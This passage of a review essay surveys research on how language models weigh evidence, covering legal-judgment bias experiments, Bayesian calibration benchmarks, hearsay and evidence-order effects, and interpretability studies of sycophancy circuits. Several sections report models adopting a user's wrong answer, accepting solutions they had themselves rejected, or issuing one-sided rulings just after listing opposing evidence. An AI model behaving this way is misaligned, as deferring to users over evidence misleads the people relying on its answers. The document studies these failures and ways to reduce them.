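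Wu then examined which qualities of a statement predicted the change. More emotional statements helped the defendant with a modest majority of models but hurt the defendant with some others. Remorse had no clear effect on half of the models. Of the rest, some became more lenient and others treated it as an admission. A match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics had a more consistent effect, making most models significantly more lenient and none significantly harsher. One simulated juror wrote, "As a father and small-business owner I trust the defendant".

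That remark would be improper reasoning for a judge, but the model may have been accurately playing the juror described in the prompt. Some of the statements were also relevant to the verdict. One defendant said she had concealed a crime to protect her family from retaliation, which could be a legal defence, and a juror changed its verdict to not guilty after reading it. JuryBench therefore measures the combined effects of evidence, emotional appeal and role-play. GPT-5.4 also wrote the cases, the statements and the jurors' profiles, so its stereotypes about how certain people think may have shaped the results.

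### Sixty-five facts that should not affect a sentence

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these tests, took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one fact at a time, and asked 16 models for a prison sentence. The 65 kinds of fact included the defendant's sex, wealth and household registration, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial. The study left out cases where the fact could legitimately matter, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

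With randomness set to its minimum, changing a fact altered the sentence the model imposed in more than 15% of cases on average. Some of these changes could still be random, so Hu and colleagues tested whether each fact moved sentences consistently in one direction. They made 96 comparisons for each model, of which about ten would be significant at the 10% level by chance even if no fact had a real effect. Of the 15 models tested at this setting, 14 had too many significant results for chance to explain.

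When the defendant's sex mattered, models were generally more lenient to women, and when household registration mattered, they tended to be harsher to people registered in rural areas. Earlier research had found the same tendencies in human courts. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately also showed more bias, perhaps because they had learned the courts' habits along with the law. Statistical significance does not measure the size of an effect, and with so many paired cases even a small effect can be significant.

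### What could explain the different results

Part of the apparent conflict may come from differences in how sensitive the experiments were. If changing the defendant had the same effect on GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal as race had in the mock sexual-assault trial, the affirmance rate would rise only from 84% to about 89%, which is too small a change to detect reliably in 100 runs. Hu and colleagues measured sentences in months across many cases, so they could also detect shifts too small to reverse a verdict.

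The kind of question probably also matters. Whether a statute requires specific direction is a question of law, which the precedent in the file settles. The jurors in the sexual-assault trial also received legal instructions, but they had to decide whom to believe, which leaves more room for assumptions about people. Sentencing leaves even more room, because the law often allows a wide range of penalties.

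The role a model is given is a less certain explanation. The juror profiles in JuryBench could lead a model to favour people like the juror it is playing. But race also affected verdicts in the sexual-assault trial, where the models had no such profiles. In the war-crimes appeal, playing a scholar changed GPT-4o's response to sympathy but playing an experimental participant did not, so the effect of a new role is hard to predict.

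Models might also recognize a published experiment and reproduce its results. Posner and Saran showed GPT-4o the case materials and asked which paper had used them, and it could not name the paper. This is weak evidence against recall, because training can influence a model's answers even if the model cannot name the source. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, reworded scenarios from earlier research to prevent recall, and irrelevant details still had effects. ChatGPT 5 Thinking rated a student's moral character 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, while people rated it 0.5 points higher. The model awarded 1.57 times as much compensation against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, while the human benchmark was three times as much. These figures are rough because each version was run only ten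 times.

A model's age explains little by itself. GPT-4o showed no sympathy effect in the appeal, but it was also one of the models in the sexual-assault trial. Some of the newer models in the appeal showed a sympathy effect and others did not. Hu and colleagues found that newer or larger models did no better, although most of the models they tested were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the role, the legal question and the model one at a time within the same case.

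### Predicting jurors and judging well

A lawyer preparing for trial may want to know how jurors will react to a piece of evidence, including how they will misjudge it. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tested whether models could predict such reactions. They asked about 1,200 people to imagine a joint robbery trial of two men, George and William. Depending on the version, George had told the police that he committed the robbery with William, with "the other person" or with someone whose name was blanked out. A fourth version implicated William only indirectly. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much the statement raised the chance that they would find William guilty.

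GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then predicted each person's rating from that person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education.

| Source of the prediction | Average error, in points | Average direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

People's own ratings differed from their group's average by 2.03 points. Predicting that average for everyone would therefore have been more accurate than any of the models, without using any facts about the individuals. The models' predictions also varied too little within groups. When George named William, GPT-4.1 predicted a rating of 9 for all 46 Black participants, although human ratings within such groups varied widely.

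Harrington and Stillwell then trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on the human answers, and its predictions came much closer to them. They had not yet set aside any answers for testing, so this does not show that the model could predict the answers of jurors it had not been trained on.

A model can judge the evidence well and still have a large prediction error. Claude gave low ratings to the statement with the blank because the statement did not identify William. GPT-4.1 reasoned that William was probably the accomplice because he was the only other person on trial. That inference may match how jurors think, but it treats the prosecution's decision to charge him as evidence of his guilt, which courts tell jurors not to do. A model should make this inference when predicting jurors but not when judging the evidence itself. Claude sometimes undervalued the statement by calling it no evidence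 at all, even though confirming that George had an accomplice gives at least some support to a case against two robbers.

The two aims overlap when the law asks what a reasonable person would think or do. *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts* calls this person "a personification of a community ideal". *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) notes that the legal scholar Kevin Tobia considers judgments of reasonableness partly statistical and partly prescriptive. On his account, surveys of ordinary people help answer the legal question but cannot settle it.

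### Whether ignoring sympathy is a merit

Formalists would count it as a strength that the officer's character did not affect GPT-4o's decisions. The law did not make guilt depend on remorse, and a judge who considers remorse when deciding guilt treats two equally guilty people differently. Formalists can also point to a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, but many also considered how serious the crime was. The researchers estimated that following a statistical model of that risk could reduce jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

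Realists reply that no legislature can foresee every case, so judges need room to depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result. Posner and Saran lean this way. They argue that if strict rule-following made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, it would make students better judges too, which they find implausible. But students could be better at ignoring one irrelevant fact and still be worse at most of a judge's work. The judges' votes also do not look like considered departures from a rule, since they affirmed more often when the precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured affirming, though that difference may be due to chance. A *Washington Post* comment, reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the judges' "manifest fallibility" and their "superior wisdom" might be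 the same thing.

Much of the dispute disappears once the question is specific. Horvat's regret has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on whether he specifically directed aid towards crimes during the war, and it has no bearing on whether the statute requires specific direction. If he were being sentenced, his regret and his work for reconciliation could be good reasons for leniency, because a sentence also depends on what the offender deserves and how he is likely to behave in future. But some personal facts are irrelevant even to sentencing. A defendant's rural registration is no reason for a longer term, so the biases that Hu and colleagues found are still errors.

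If the judges in the experiment were typical, the same regret is relevant to predicting how judges will vote. GPT-4o largely ignored it in that task too, predicting almost the same number of votes for every version of the case. Ignoring the regret was correct for the legal question, but GPT-4o did not adjust when asked to predict votes.

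## How closely models' beliefs follow the strength of the evidence

Most of the experiments described so far used material with no value as evidence, or a source whose reliability the experimenter invented. Real evidence varies in strength, and a model that weighs it well should revise its beliefs a lot for a strong result, a little for a weak one and not at all for an irrelevant one.

### Biological hypotheses and real results

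Igoe and colleagues built a benchmark called EDB-Bio from published biological data. Each of its 96,000 cases states a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. A real experiment has tested the hypothesis directly, but its result is hidden from the model. The model sees up to 16 other results, which might include the drug's effect on the same gene in other cells, the effects of related drugs, and unrelated measurements. Other cases are about whether cancer cells need a particular gene to grow, or whether a genetic variant affects a human trait. The hidden experiment supports the hypothesis in half of the cases.

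The researchers asked the model for a probability with no results, then with the first result, then with the first two, and so on. They took the change in log-odds at each step as the weight the model gave the newest result. If the probability rises from 30% to 60%, the odds go from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5, so the model gave the result a weight of 5.4 decibans.

Igoe and colleagues checked the updates against the hidden outcomes. Without the true likelihood ratio of each result, which nobody knows, they could not calculate the excess in a single update. They grouped a model's updates by size and compared hypotheses that had started from similar probabilities. If the updates are the right size, the odds of being supported should be 5 decibans higher for hypotheses that gained 5 decibans than for hypotheses that barely moved.

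β is the slope of this relationship. It is 1 if the model's updates are calibrated, below 1 if the model overreacts and above 1 if it underreacts. The lowest value was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning. At that slope, an update of 10 decibans should have been only 1.3 decibans, so a model that moved from 50% to 91% should have moved only to 57%.

Every model had a β below 1, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Random variation in a model's stated probability from run to run accounts for part of this, because a random jump looks like a large update unrelated to the truth, which lowers β. But a version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give the same number every time still had a β of 0.41, so random variation is unlikely to explain all of the overreaction.

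Qwen3 without reasoning also combined results inconsistently. The weight it gave to a supporting and a refuting result together differed by 7.5 decibans from the sum of the weights it gave them separately. The combined weight should equal the sum if the results are independent. Some of these results may overlap, but the discrepancy is large.

### Good ranking and poor probabilities

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were fairly good at telling which hypotheses were more likely. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen supported hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.737 and Opus 5 scored 0.752.

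Their probabilities were much less useful. Neither model's Brier score was significantly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis is supported and 0 if it is not.

A model can rank hypotheses well and still score badly if its probabilities are all too low. Suppose it gives every supported hypothesis 30% and every unsupported one 10%. Its ranking is perfect, but its Brier score is the average of 0.7² and 0.1², which is 0.25. The released models had a milder form of this problem, since hypotheses were supported more often than the models predicted.

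This is understandable, because only about 9% of the drug measurements in the original data showed a significant effect, and only about 10% of the tests of whether cells need a gene came out positive. A model trained on the fact that such results are rare should start with a low probability, and it could not infer from biology that the benchmark's designers had balanced the cases. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, the probabilities improved modestly but the ranking got worse, so an unsuitable starting point is only part of the problem. It does not explain the low values of β, because that measure compares hypotheses with similar starting probabilities.

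### Which results the models overrated

On average, all the models' belief in a hypothesis rose after supporting results, fell after refuting ones and changed only slightly after inconclusive ones. The models were worse at judging relevance. Expert bioinformaticians had ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance for each type of hypothesis. For the drug hypotheses, they ranked results for the same drug in other cells highest, followed by results for drugs that act in the same way, results for other drugs in the same cells, a summary of the drug's effects across the whole genome, and unrelated measurements.

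The released models gave the genome-wide summary too much weight by this standard. The summary concerns the right drug and the right cells, which may make it look more relevant than it is, but it contains little information about the gene in question. The models also gave too little weight to evidence from drugs that act in the same way. This finding is less certain, because the versions trained on real outcomes did the same, and the experts may have ranked this evidence too high.

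### How much a model's first opinion counts

In Bayes' rule, the prior odds count in full however strong the new evidence is. Kawada and Kellis tested whether models follow this in more than ten million trials, with twelve open models of up to 70 billion parameters. They describe a model's response to a message that proposes an answer with an equation in log-odds:

log-odds after = *w* × log-odds before + weight given to the message

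The prior weight, *w*, is 1 for a Bayesian. To estimate it, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred each of several wrong answers to the right one, before and after a message proposed that wrong answer. On multi-step arithmetic, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. In other subjects, including word problems and physics, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.69.

In their example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of 127. Suppose that the model on its own favours 127 over 137 by 8 to 1, or 9 decibans, and that the calculator is unreliable, so its report adds only 6 decibans in favour of 137. By Bayes' rule, 127 should stay ahead by 3 decibans, or 2 to 1. With a prior weight of 0.4, only 3.6 of the 9 decibans count, and 137 ends up ahead by 2.4 decibans, or about 1.7 to 1. The model gives the wrong answer even though it has judged the calculator's reliability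 correctly.

Checking the last digit would not have caught this error. Because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 is 7, the answer must end in 7, which rules out 138 but not 137. To reject 137, the model has to do the full calculation. Kawada and Kellis tested whether models use the last digit by comparing wrong answers that the model had treated as about equally plausible beforehand. The last digit made a clear difference in two Gemma models and almost none in the Llama models.

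The prior weight also depended on whether a user or a tool proposed the answer. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 for the user and from 0.00 to 0.44 for the tool, and it was lower for the tool in all nine models. A trustworthy tool deserves more influence, but that should come from a larger weight on its report rather than a smaller prior weight, because the calculator's reply doesn't weaken the model's own reasons for preferring 127.

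The models could not verify where a message came from, so they responded to its wording. They adopted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed it" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by the same number. The median difference was about 18 percentage points, and any user can gain this extra influence by claiming to have used a calculator.

### Errors the model was already prone to

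To find each model's typical mistakes, Kawada and Kellis had it answer each problem 48 times with no outside message. They then showed the model its own most common wrong answer or, for comparison, a wrong answer of similar size that it had not given. All nine models accepted their own typical errors more often than the comparison answers. Gemma 4 31B accepted 65% of its own errors and 6% of the others. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted 99% of their own errors and about 65% of the others.

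A Bayesian would also be easier to persuade of an answer it already found plausible, so this preference is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when the source makes the same mistakes as the model, as another model trained on similar data might, because an answer the source often gives by mistake is weaker evidence. In most of the problems where a model had a typical error, it already gave that error a higher probability than the truth, and a message repeating the error made this worse.

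### When a wrong answer helps

Wrong advice can sometimes help a model. On problems it could almost never solve alone, a model's success rate rose from 0.4% to 15.6% when it was shown a wrong answer close to the right one. On problems it usually solved, the same kind of advice cut its success rate from 76% to 22% in one comparison and from 100% to 41% in another.

Whether a source is worth consulting therefore depends on the model as well as the source. Let *G* be the model's accuracy alone, *P*₊ its accuracy when shown a right answer and *P*₋ its accuracy when shown a wrong one. If right answers help more than wrong ones, consulting the source raises accuracy when the source is right more often than

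(*G* − *P*₋) / (*P*₊ − *P*₋)

A model might, for example, be right 70% of the time alone, 95% of the time when a source gives it a right answer and 30% of the time when the source gives it a wrong one. The source would then improve the model's accuracy only if it were right more than 62% of the time. Across the nine models, this threshold ranged from about zero on hard problems to at least 95% on easier ones, so no fixed policy towards a source can suit both kinds of problem.

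If a developer has to choose one policy anyway, these results favour always consulting the source over never consulting it. Kawada and Kellis considered a source that is right 80% of the time and whose errors are all near misses, with problems spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty. Compared with consulting the source only when it helps, always consulting it lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points, depending on the model, and never consulting it lowered accuracy by between 18 and 35 points.

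### Larger models are more coherent

Researchers can also compare a model's updates with its own assumptions. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used short passages such as "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is", followed by either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. They measured how much the first sentence raised the odds of Austen over Shakespeare. They also put the author's name first and measured how much more probability the model gave the sentence about social observers after Austen than after Shakespeare. The two numbers should be equal under Bayes' rule.

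Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the two numbers rose with model size in all five families tested, apart from one pair of GPT-2 models. In Llama 3, it rose from 0.66 at about 1 billion parameters to 0.74 at 8 billion. The models had at most about 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text, so the trend may not extend to current assistants.

Correlation also ignores the size of the updates, so a model that made every update half as large as it should be would still have a correlation of 1. All the models underreacted, typically moving a third to a half as far as their own probabilities implied. This is compatible with the overreaction in EDB-Bio because the two studies use different standards. A model can move less than its own likelihood ratios imply and still move too far if those ratios are too extreme. Imran and colleagues suspect that their result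 has to do with how improbable the evidence sentences were compared with the names.

### Facts and hearsay

Evidence that someone reports is usually worth less than the same evidence known to be true, which is one reason courts restrict hearsay. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models account for this difference. A model read a description of an everyday scene and judged how likely a statement about it was. It then judged the statement again after reading one new piece of information, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". For each statement, one piece of information made it more likely and another made it less likely.

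In all 15 setups, the new information moved the models in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points when presented as fact. In 13 of them, hearsay moved the models significantly less, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The table shows the average change for five of the setups.

| Model | Supporting, as fact | Opposing, as fact | Supporting, as hearsay | Opposing, as hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
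| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | −24.7 | +23.3 | −16.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | +27.9 | −28.7 | +24.9 | −23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | −18.6 | +24.0 | −13.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | +14.4 | −25.6 | +4.7 | −25.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | −17.3 | +16.1 | −17.2 |

Discounting hearsay is sensible, but Jhang makes no claim about how large the discount should be. Under the simplifying assumption that a speaker either knows the fact or says something uninformative, the shift should be proportional to the chance that the speaker knows. GPT-6.1 Sol's average shift fell from 25.3 points to 19.9, 79% of its original size, so the model behaved roughly as though an anonymous speaker knew the fact four times in five. That is plausible for casual remarks about everyday scenes. It is harder to justify a discount that applies mainly to opposing information, as GPT-6.1 Sol's did, or mainly to supporting information,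 as OLMo-2's did.

The average shift was smaller with hearsay partly because the models moved in the wrong direction more often. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 11.7% of the time with hearsay and 9.2% with facts, and OLMo-2 did so 22% of the time with hearsay and 16% with facts. Caution alone would not explain this, because trusting a speaker less would make a shift smaller without reversing its direction.

How a researcher asks for a probability can affect the result more than whether the evidence is fact or hearsay. When Jhang asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them, instead of one number, OLMo-2's average shift fell from 20.0 points to 6.3, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell only from 25.3 to 22.8. A stated probability is therefore an imperfect measure of what a model believes, especially for small models.

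### The order of the evidence

The order in which a model reads a fixed set of evidence should not change its conclusion. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested this on trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They divided each trial into pieces of evidence and showed them to a model in three rounds, starting with either the most incriminating evidence or the evidence most favourable to the defendant. Six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a primacy bias, in which early evidence counts for too much.

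After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when it had seen the incriminating evidence and 22% when it had seen the favourable evidence. Much of this difference is legitimate because the model had seen different evidence in the two versions. Only a difference that remains after the third round is an order effect. Conviction rates fell sharply when weaker evidence followed strong evidence of guilt. This fall is correct if the later evidence favours the defendant, but if that evidence is only weak evidence of guilt, the fall would resemble the dilution effect in people.

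Kawada and Kellis found the opposite bias on arithmetic, where the later of two messages had more influence. Their equation predicts this because the model discounts its earlier belief, including what it took from the first message, with each new message. Suppose the prior weight is 0.4, the model starts with even odds, and two independent messages are each worth 6 decibans. If the messages disagree, they should cancel, but the model favors the later one by 3.6 decibans. If they agree, they should add up to 12 decibans, but the total is only 8.4. The models did correctly ignore most of the effect of an exact repetition of the same message, which adds no new evidence.

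### Listing the opposing evidence and ruling anyway

Models that check facts often face evidence on both sides of a claim. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models, using little or no reasoning, 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The prompt explained at length when to choose "conflicting" and included three worked examples, but the models still answered "supported" or "refuted" on 21% to 48% of the claims. With a prompt that only named the four options, they did so on 59% to 64%.

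One possible explanation is that the models had not detected the conflict. To test this, Xu had them list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict.

| Model | Ruled one way on conflicting claims | One-sided rulings after listing opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 13 of 37 |

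The first column comes from the original prompt and the second from the version with lists. About two thirds of the one-sided rulings that GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave in the version with lists came just after the model had written down evidence for the other side, typically two items. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap on logic puzzles, where models adopted solutions that they had rejected when asked to check them separately.

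A one-sided ruling can still be a fair reading of mixed evidence. If the evidence against a claim is worth 20 decibans and the evidence for it is worth 5, a judge who started at even odds should be 97% sure that the claim is false. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. An earlier panel of three models ruled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%. This ruling breaks the task's rules, but many people would call it a sensible summary. Also, no independent reviewers confirmed the dataset's labels.

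The panel's confidence suggests that the opposing evidence had little effect. Confidence averaged 90% when the panel wrongly ruled one way on claims with conflicting evidence, and 93% when it ruled correctly on claims with one-sided evidence.

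## How a cue reaches the answer inside the model

When "I think it's B" changes the answer to the Titan question, some part of the model has to carry information from the user's sentence to the position where the answer begins. Researchers look for that part by reading and altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each position in the text at each layer. This requires access to the model's parameters, or weights, so nearly all of the work is on open models, mostly with fewer than 15 billion parameters. These models usually answer without reasoning first.

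### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to distinguish runs where the model follows the user from runs where it doesn't. If the probe does well on new questions, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Patching tests whether the model uses a particular activation to produce its answer. A researcher runs the Titan prompt with and without the user's guess, then repeats the run with the guess while replacing one activation with its value from the run without it. Suppose the model favours C over B by 8.5 decibans without the guess and B over C by 3 decibans with it, a shift of 11.5. If replacing one attention head's output puts C back ahead by about 2.7 decibans, the patch has undone half of the shift, so that head's output affects the answer. But the head may have nothing to do with users' opinions.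 A head in a late layer might pass on whatever answer the earlier layers produced, and patching it would also restore C.

Steering adds a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations. Researchers often compute the direction as the average difference in activations between two kinds of run. If adding it changes the answers, and adding a random direction of the same size has little effect, the direction can influence the answer. This doesn't prove the model normally uses the direction, and adding a large one can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use.

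Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. Because this changes the model on every prompt, researchers can check which other behaviours depend on the same weights. They also have to check that pruning has not simply damaged the model.

### From the user's sentence to the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated the heads that carry an opinion from those that select an answer. They started with science questions that a model answered correctly until the user endorsed a wrong option. They also wrote a version with no opinion, in which the right option and a wrong one swapped letters. Both versions change the letter the model gives, so a patch that has an effect only in the first version shows which heads carry the opinion.

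In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, patches at the answer position began to undo the opinion's effect around layer 12. In the version with exchanged letters, patches had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the answer position several layers before the model selects an answer, and then biases the selection. A small set of early attention heads carries the opinion. Probes on these heads' outputs could identify the user's option but were poor at identifying the correct one. Switching off a few of the heads removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

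Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same on questions without lettered options, so these heads do more than copy a letter. The prompt "Are you sure?", which names no alternative answer, worked through a different set of heads that suppressed the model's first answer. This fits Yao and colleagues' evidence that models treat an objection to their answer differently from a claim that comes with the question.

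A number also has more influence when the prompt presents it as an answer. When Kawada and Kellis put wrong answers to arithmetic problems in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B repeated 86% of them. The rate fell to 33% when the same numbers appeared in the same place but belonged to an unrelated problem.

### Readers and writers

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues tested whether different cues affect the answer through the same attention heads. They describe a circuit, which is a small group of components that together produce a behaviour, and identify two kinds of head in it. Reader heads attend most strongly from the answer position to the letter that the cue names. Writer heads usually attend elsewhere, but patching them restores many correct answers, so they appear to carry the cue's effect towards the output.

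The researchers patched attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how many flips each one reversed. They then patched the top-ranked heads at the same time, mostly on flips they had not used for the ranking. The flips came from four cues: a user's suggestion, a planted earlier answer, a distractor fact and a mislabelled example.

| Model | Heads patched | Flips reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 92% |
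| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's suggestions only | 7 | 80% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of flips in the first three models. In Llama and Gemma 2 9B, the researchers also chose heads while leaving out one type of cue, and those heads still reversed between 60% and 98% of the flips that cue had caused. This is good evidence that the cues share a route in multiple-choice questions.

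The evidence for the readers' role is weaker. The letter B also appears in the list of options, so a head may attend to it because the model is about to answer B. Gupta and colleagues tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma 2 2B. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only one when the researchers held the writers at their cued values. The readers' effect therefore passes through the writers, but so does the effect of other heads. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, but only three with the writers held. In the larger models, most readers had almost no effect when patched alone.

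The circuit also accounts for a much smaller share of flips when a model answers in its own words. Patching it reversed 16% of these flips in Gemma 2 2B and 7% in Llama, where patching random heads reversed almost as many. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues' result on questions without lettered options, because they compared which early heads mattered most and did not measure how many flips those heads could account for.

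### What later training changes

If training a base model into an assistant had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their earlier weights should remove it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's weights for the readers and writers into a Tülu 3 assistant. They copied both the weights that help determine where a head attends and those that shape what it sends onward. After the copy, the assistant gave the cued answer on 81% to 82% of the test prompts, compared with 80% before.

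A base model that had learned from 200 ordinary examples to follow cues in the chat format also relied on these heads. Patching the eight heads found in Llama's finished assistant reversed 54% to 73% of the base model's flips. The brief training seems to have brought existing heads into use.

The final stage of reinforcement learning, which made cues more effective, mainly changed where the model attends. For both Tülu 3 8B and OLMo-2 7B, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the versions from before and after this stage, in six middle layers just below the readers. The swap moved each version's response to a user's suggestion 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's response.

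In Tülu 3, some random sets of layers did as well as the middle layers. Those sets included the layer that contains the main writer, which may explain why the middle layers did not seem special at first. New random sets that avoided the circuit moved the response by less than 30%. The researchers noticed the writer's role only after seeing the first results and ran the new test on the same questions, so the explanation still needs a test on new questions.

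A loss of confidence does not explain the change. The final stage did not reliably make the models less sure of their answers to uncued questions. Steering a model towards greater confidence also had no consistent effect on how often it followed cues.

### Whether good and bad updating share parts

Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce the cue's influence in Gemma 2 2B by cutting the attention weight on "I think the answer is B" to a tenth before rescaling. The share of answers that matched a wrong suggestion fell from 84% to 31%, compared with 14% when there was no suggestion. But accuracy with a correct suggestion also fell, from 98% to 67%, compared with 57% when the model could not attend to the suggestion at all. The intervention therefore removed about three quarters of both the harm and the benefit.

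The sentence is the same whether B is right or wrong, so no method that acts on the sentence alone could tell the two cases apart. A fairer test is to check whether the parts of the model that respond to an unsupported claim also respond to a reliable source.

Shapira and colleagues tested this by pruning. They began with 512 examples in which a model had given in to a user, and estimated how removing each weight would affect those responses. If *w* is a weight and *L* measures how improbable the model finds a response, setting the weight to zero changes *L* by approximately

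−*w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

A large positive score means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary factual answers and for following instructions. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of the eligible weights.

Sycophancy fell in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, including on new questions, new wordings and other kinds of pressure. The models did about as well as before on general tests, and they could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. But they corrected fewer of their own mistakes when an expert, a reference work or a tool pointed to the right answer. The examples the researchers used to choose the weights included no such sources.

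A repeat of the selection using only examples of reliable sources shared about a third of its 1,000 weights with the sycophancy selection. Two random sets of this size would almost never share even one weight, but repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore share some, but not most, of their most important weights. The method also did not protect good updating, so it could select weights that support it. A selection that protected good updating might do less harm.

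In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when a user merely insists on a wrong answer and when a note supports the right one. They found that preference training to improve one response often impaired the other, so they looked for parts of the model that contribute to both. In four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they estimated which attention heads and neurons (another kind of small unit inside each layer) contributed most to each response. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the two responses shared 26 to 35 of their top 50 heads and 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons.

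They also computed a steering direction for each behaviour and measured the similarity between directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, depending on the model and dataset, and was typically about 0.6.

These figures may overstate how much the two behaviours specifically share. Ma and colleagues measured both against a conversation with no second message, so both measurements include the effect of receiving any follow-up. Components that help output a new answer would also rank highly for both behaviours. For the questions about misconceptions, a language model wrote the supporting notes from the correct answers, so both behaviours might involve copying an answer from the message. Shapira and colleagues' pruning is stronger evidence of sharing, because it targeted one behaviour and changed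 the other.

### Trying to separate the two

Steering against bad updating can also weaken good updating because the two directions have a cosine of 0.6. Pushing a model 10 units against the bad-updating direction also pushes it 6 units against the good-updating direction. To remove this side effect, Ma and colleagues subtracted from each direction the part that lay along the other. Each direction keeps 80% of its original length, which is still plenty for steering.

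The researchers counted a setting as selective if the model made more corrections without giving in to users more often, both when the note stood alone and when the user presented it as their own claim. Separating the directions helped modestly, raising the number of selective settings from 5 of 36 to 10. But the number fell from two to one in Llama 3.1 8B, and the best result for Gemma 3 4B came without the separation. Qwen3 8B's only selective setting raised corrections by just 1.3 percentage points and left its rate of giving in unchanged.

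Different bad cues can also have different directions. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy*, Gupta and colleagues computed a direction for each of seven cues by comparing a model's activations when it followed the cue with those when it resisted. The directions for a user's suggestion and a planted earlier answer had a cosine similarity of −0.25 in Llama and no more than 0.40 in any of the five models. Subtracting the cue directions corrected 7% to 20% of the errors caused by the cues, depending on the model, compared with less than 5% for random directions. It also preserved at least 90% of correct answers.

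This need not conflict with the finding that one circuit serves several cues, because the same heads can respond to more than one direction. One cue's direction also corrected some of the errors caused by other cues. In Llama, at a stronger setting, it corrected 22% of them, compared with 29% for the cue's own direction and under 1% for a random one. The most likely explanation is that different cues produce partly separate signals that converge on shared heads. A method might exploit that separation, but this experiment tested only bad cues, so it does not show that good evidence has a direction of its own.

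### Rejecting an answer and using it anyway

A model can recognize a bad answer and still adopt it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with puzzles that ask for a set of true-or-false values satisfying many conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Solutions to these puzzles can be hard to find but are easy to check. Twelve models saw proposed solutions that broke at least one condition. They adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions that they had rejected when asked to check them separately. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the proposed solutions, although it rejected each one when checking it.

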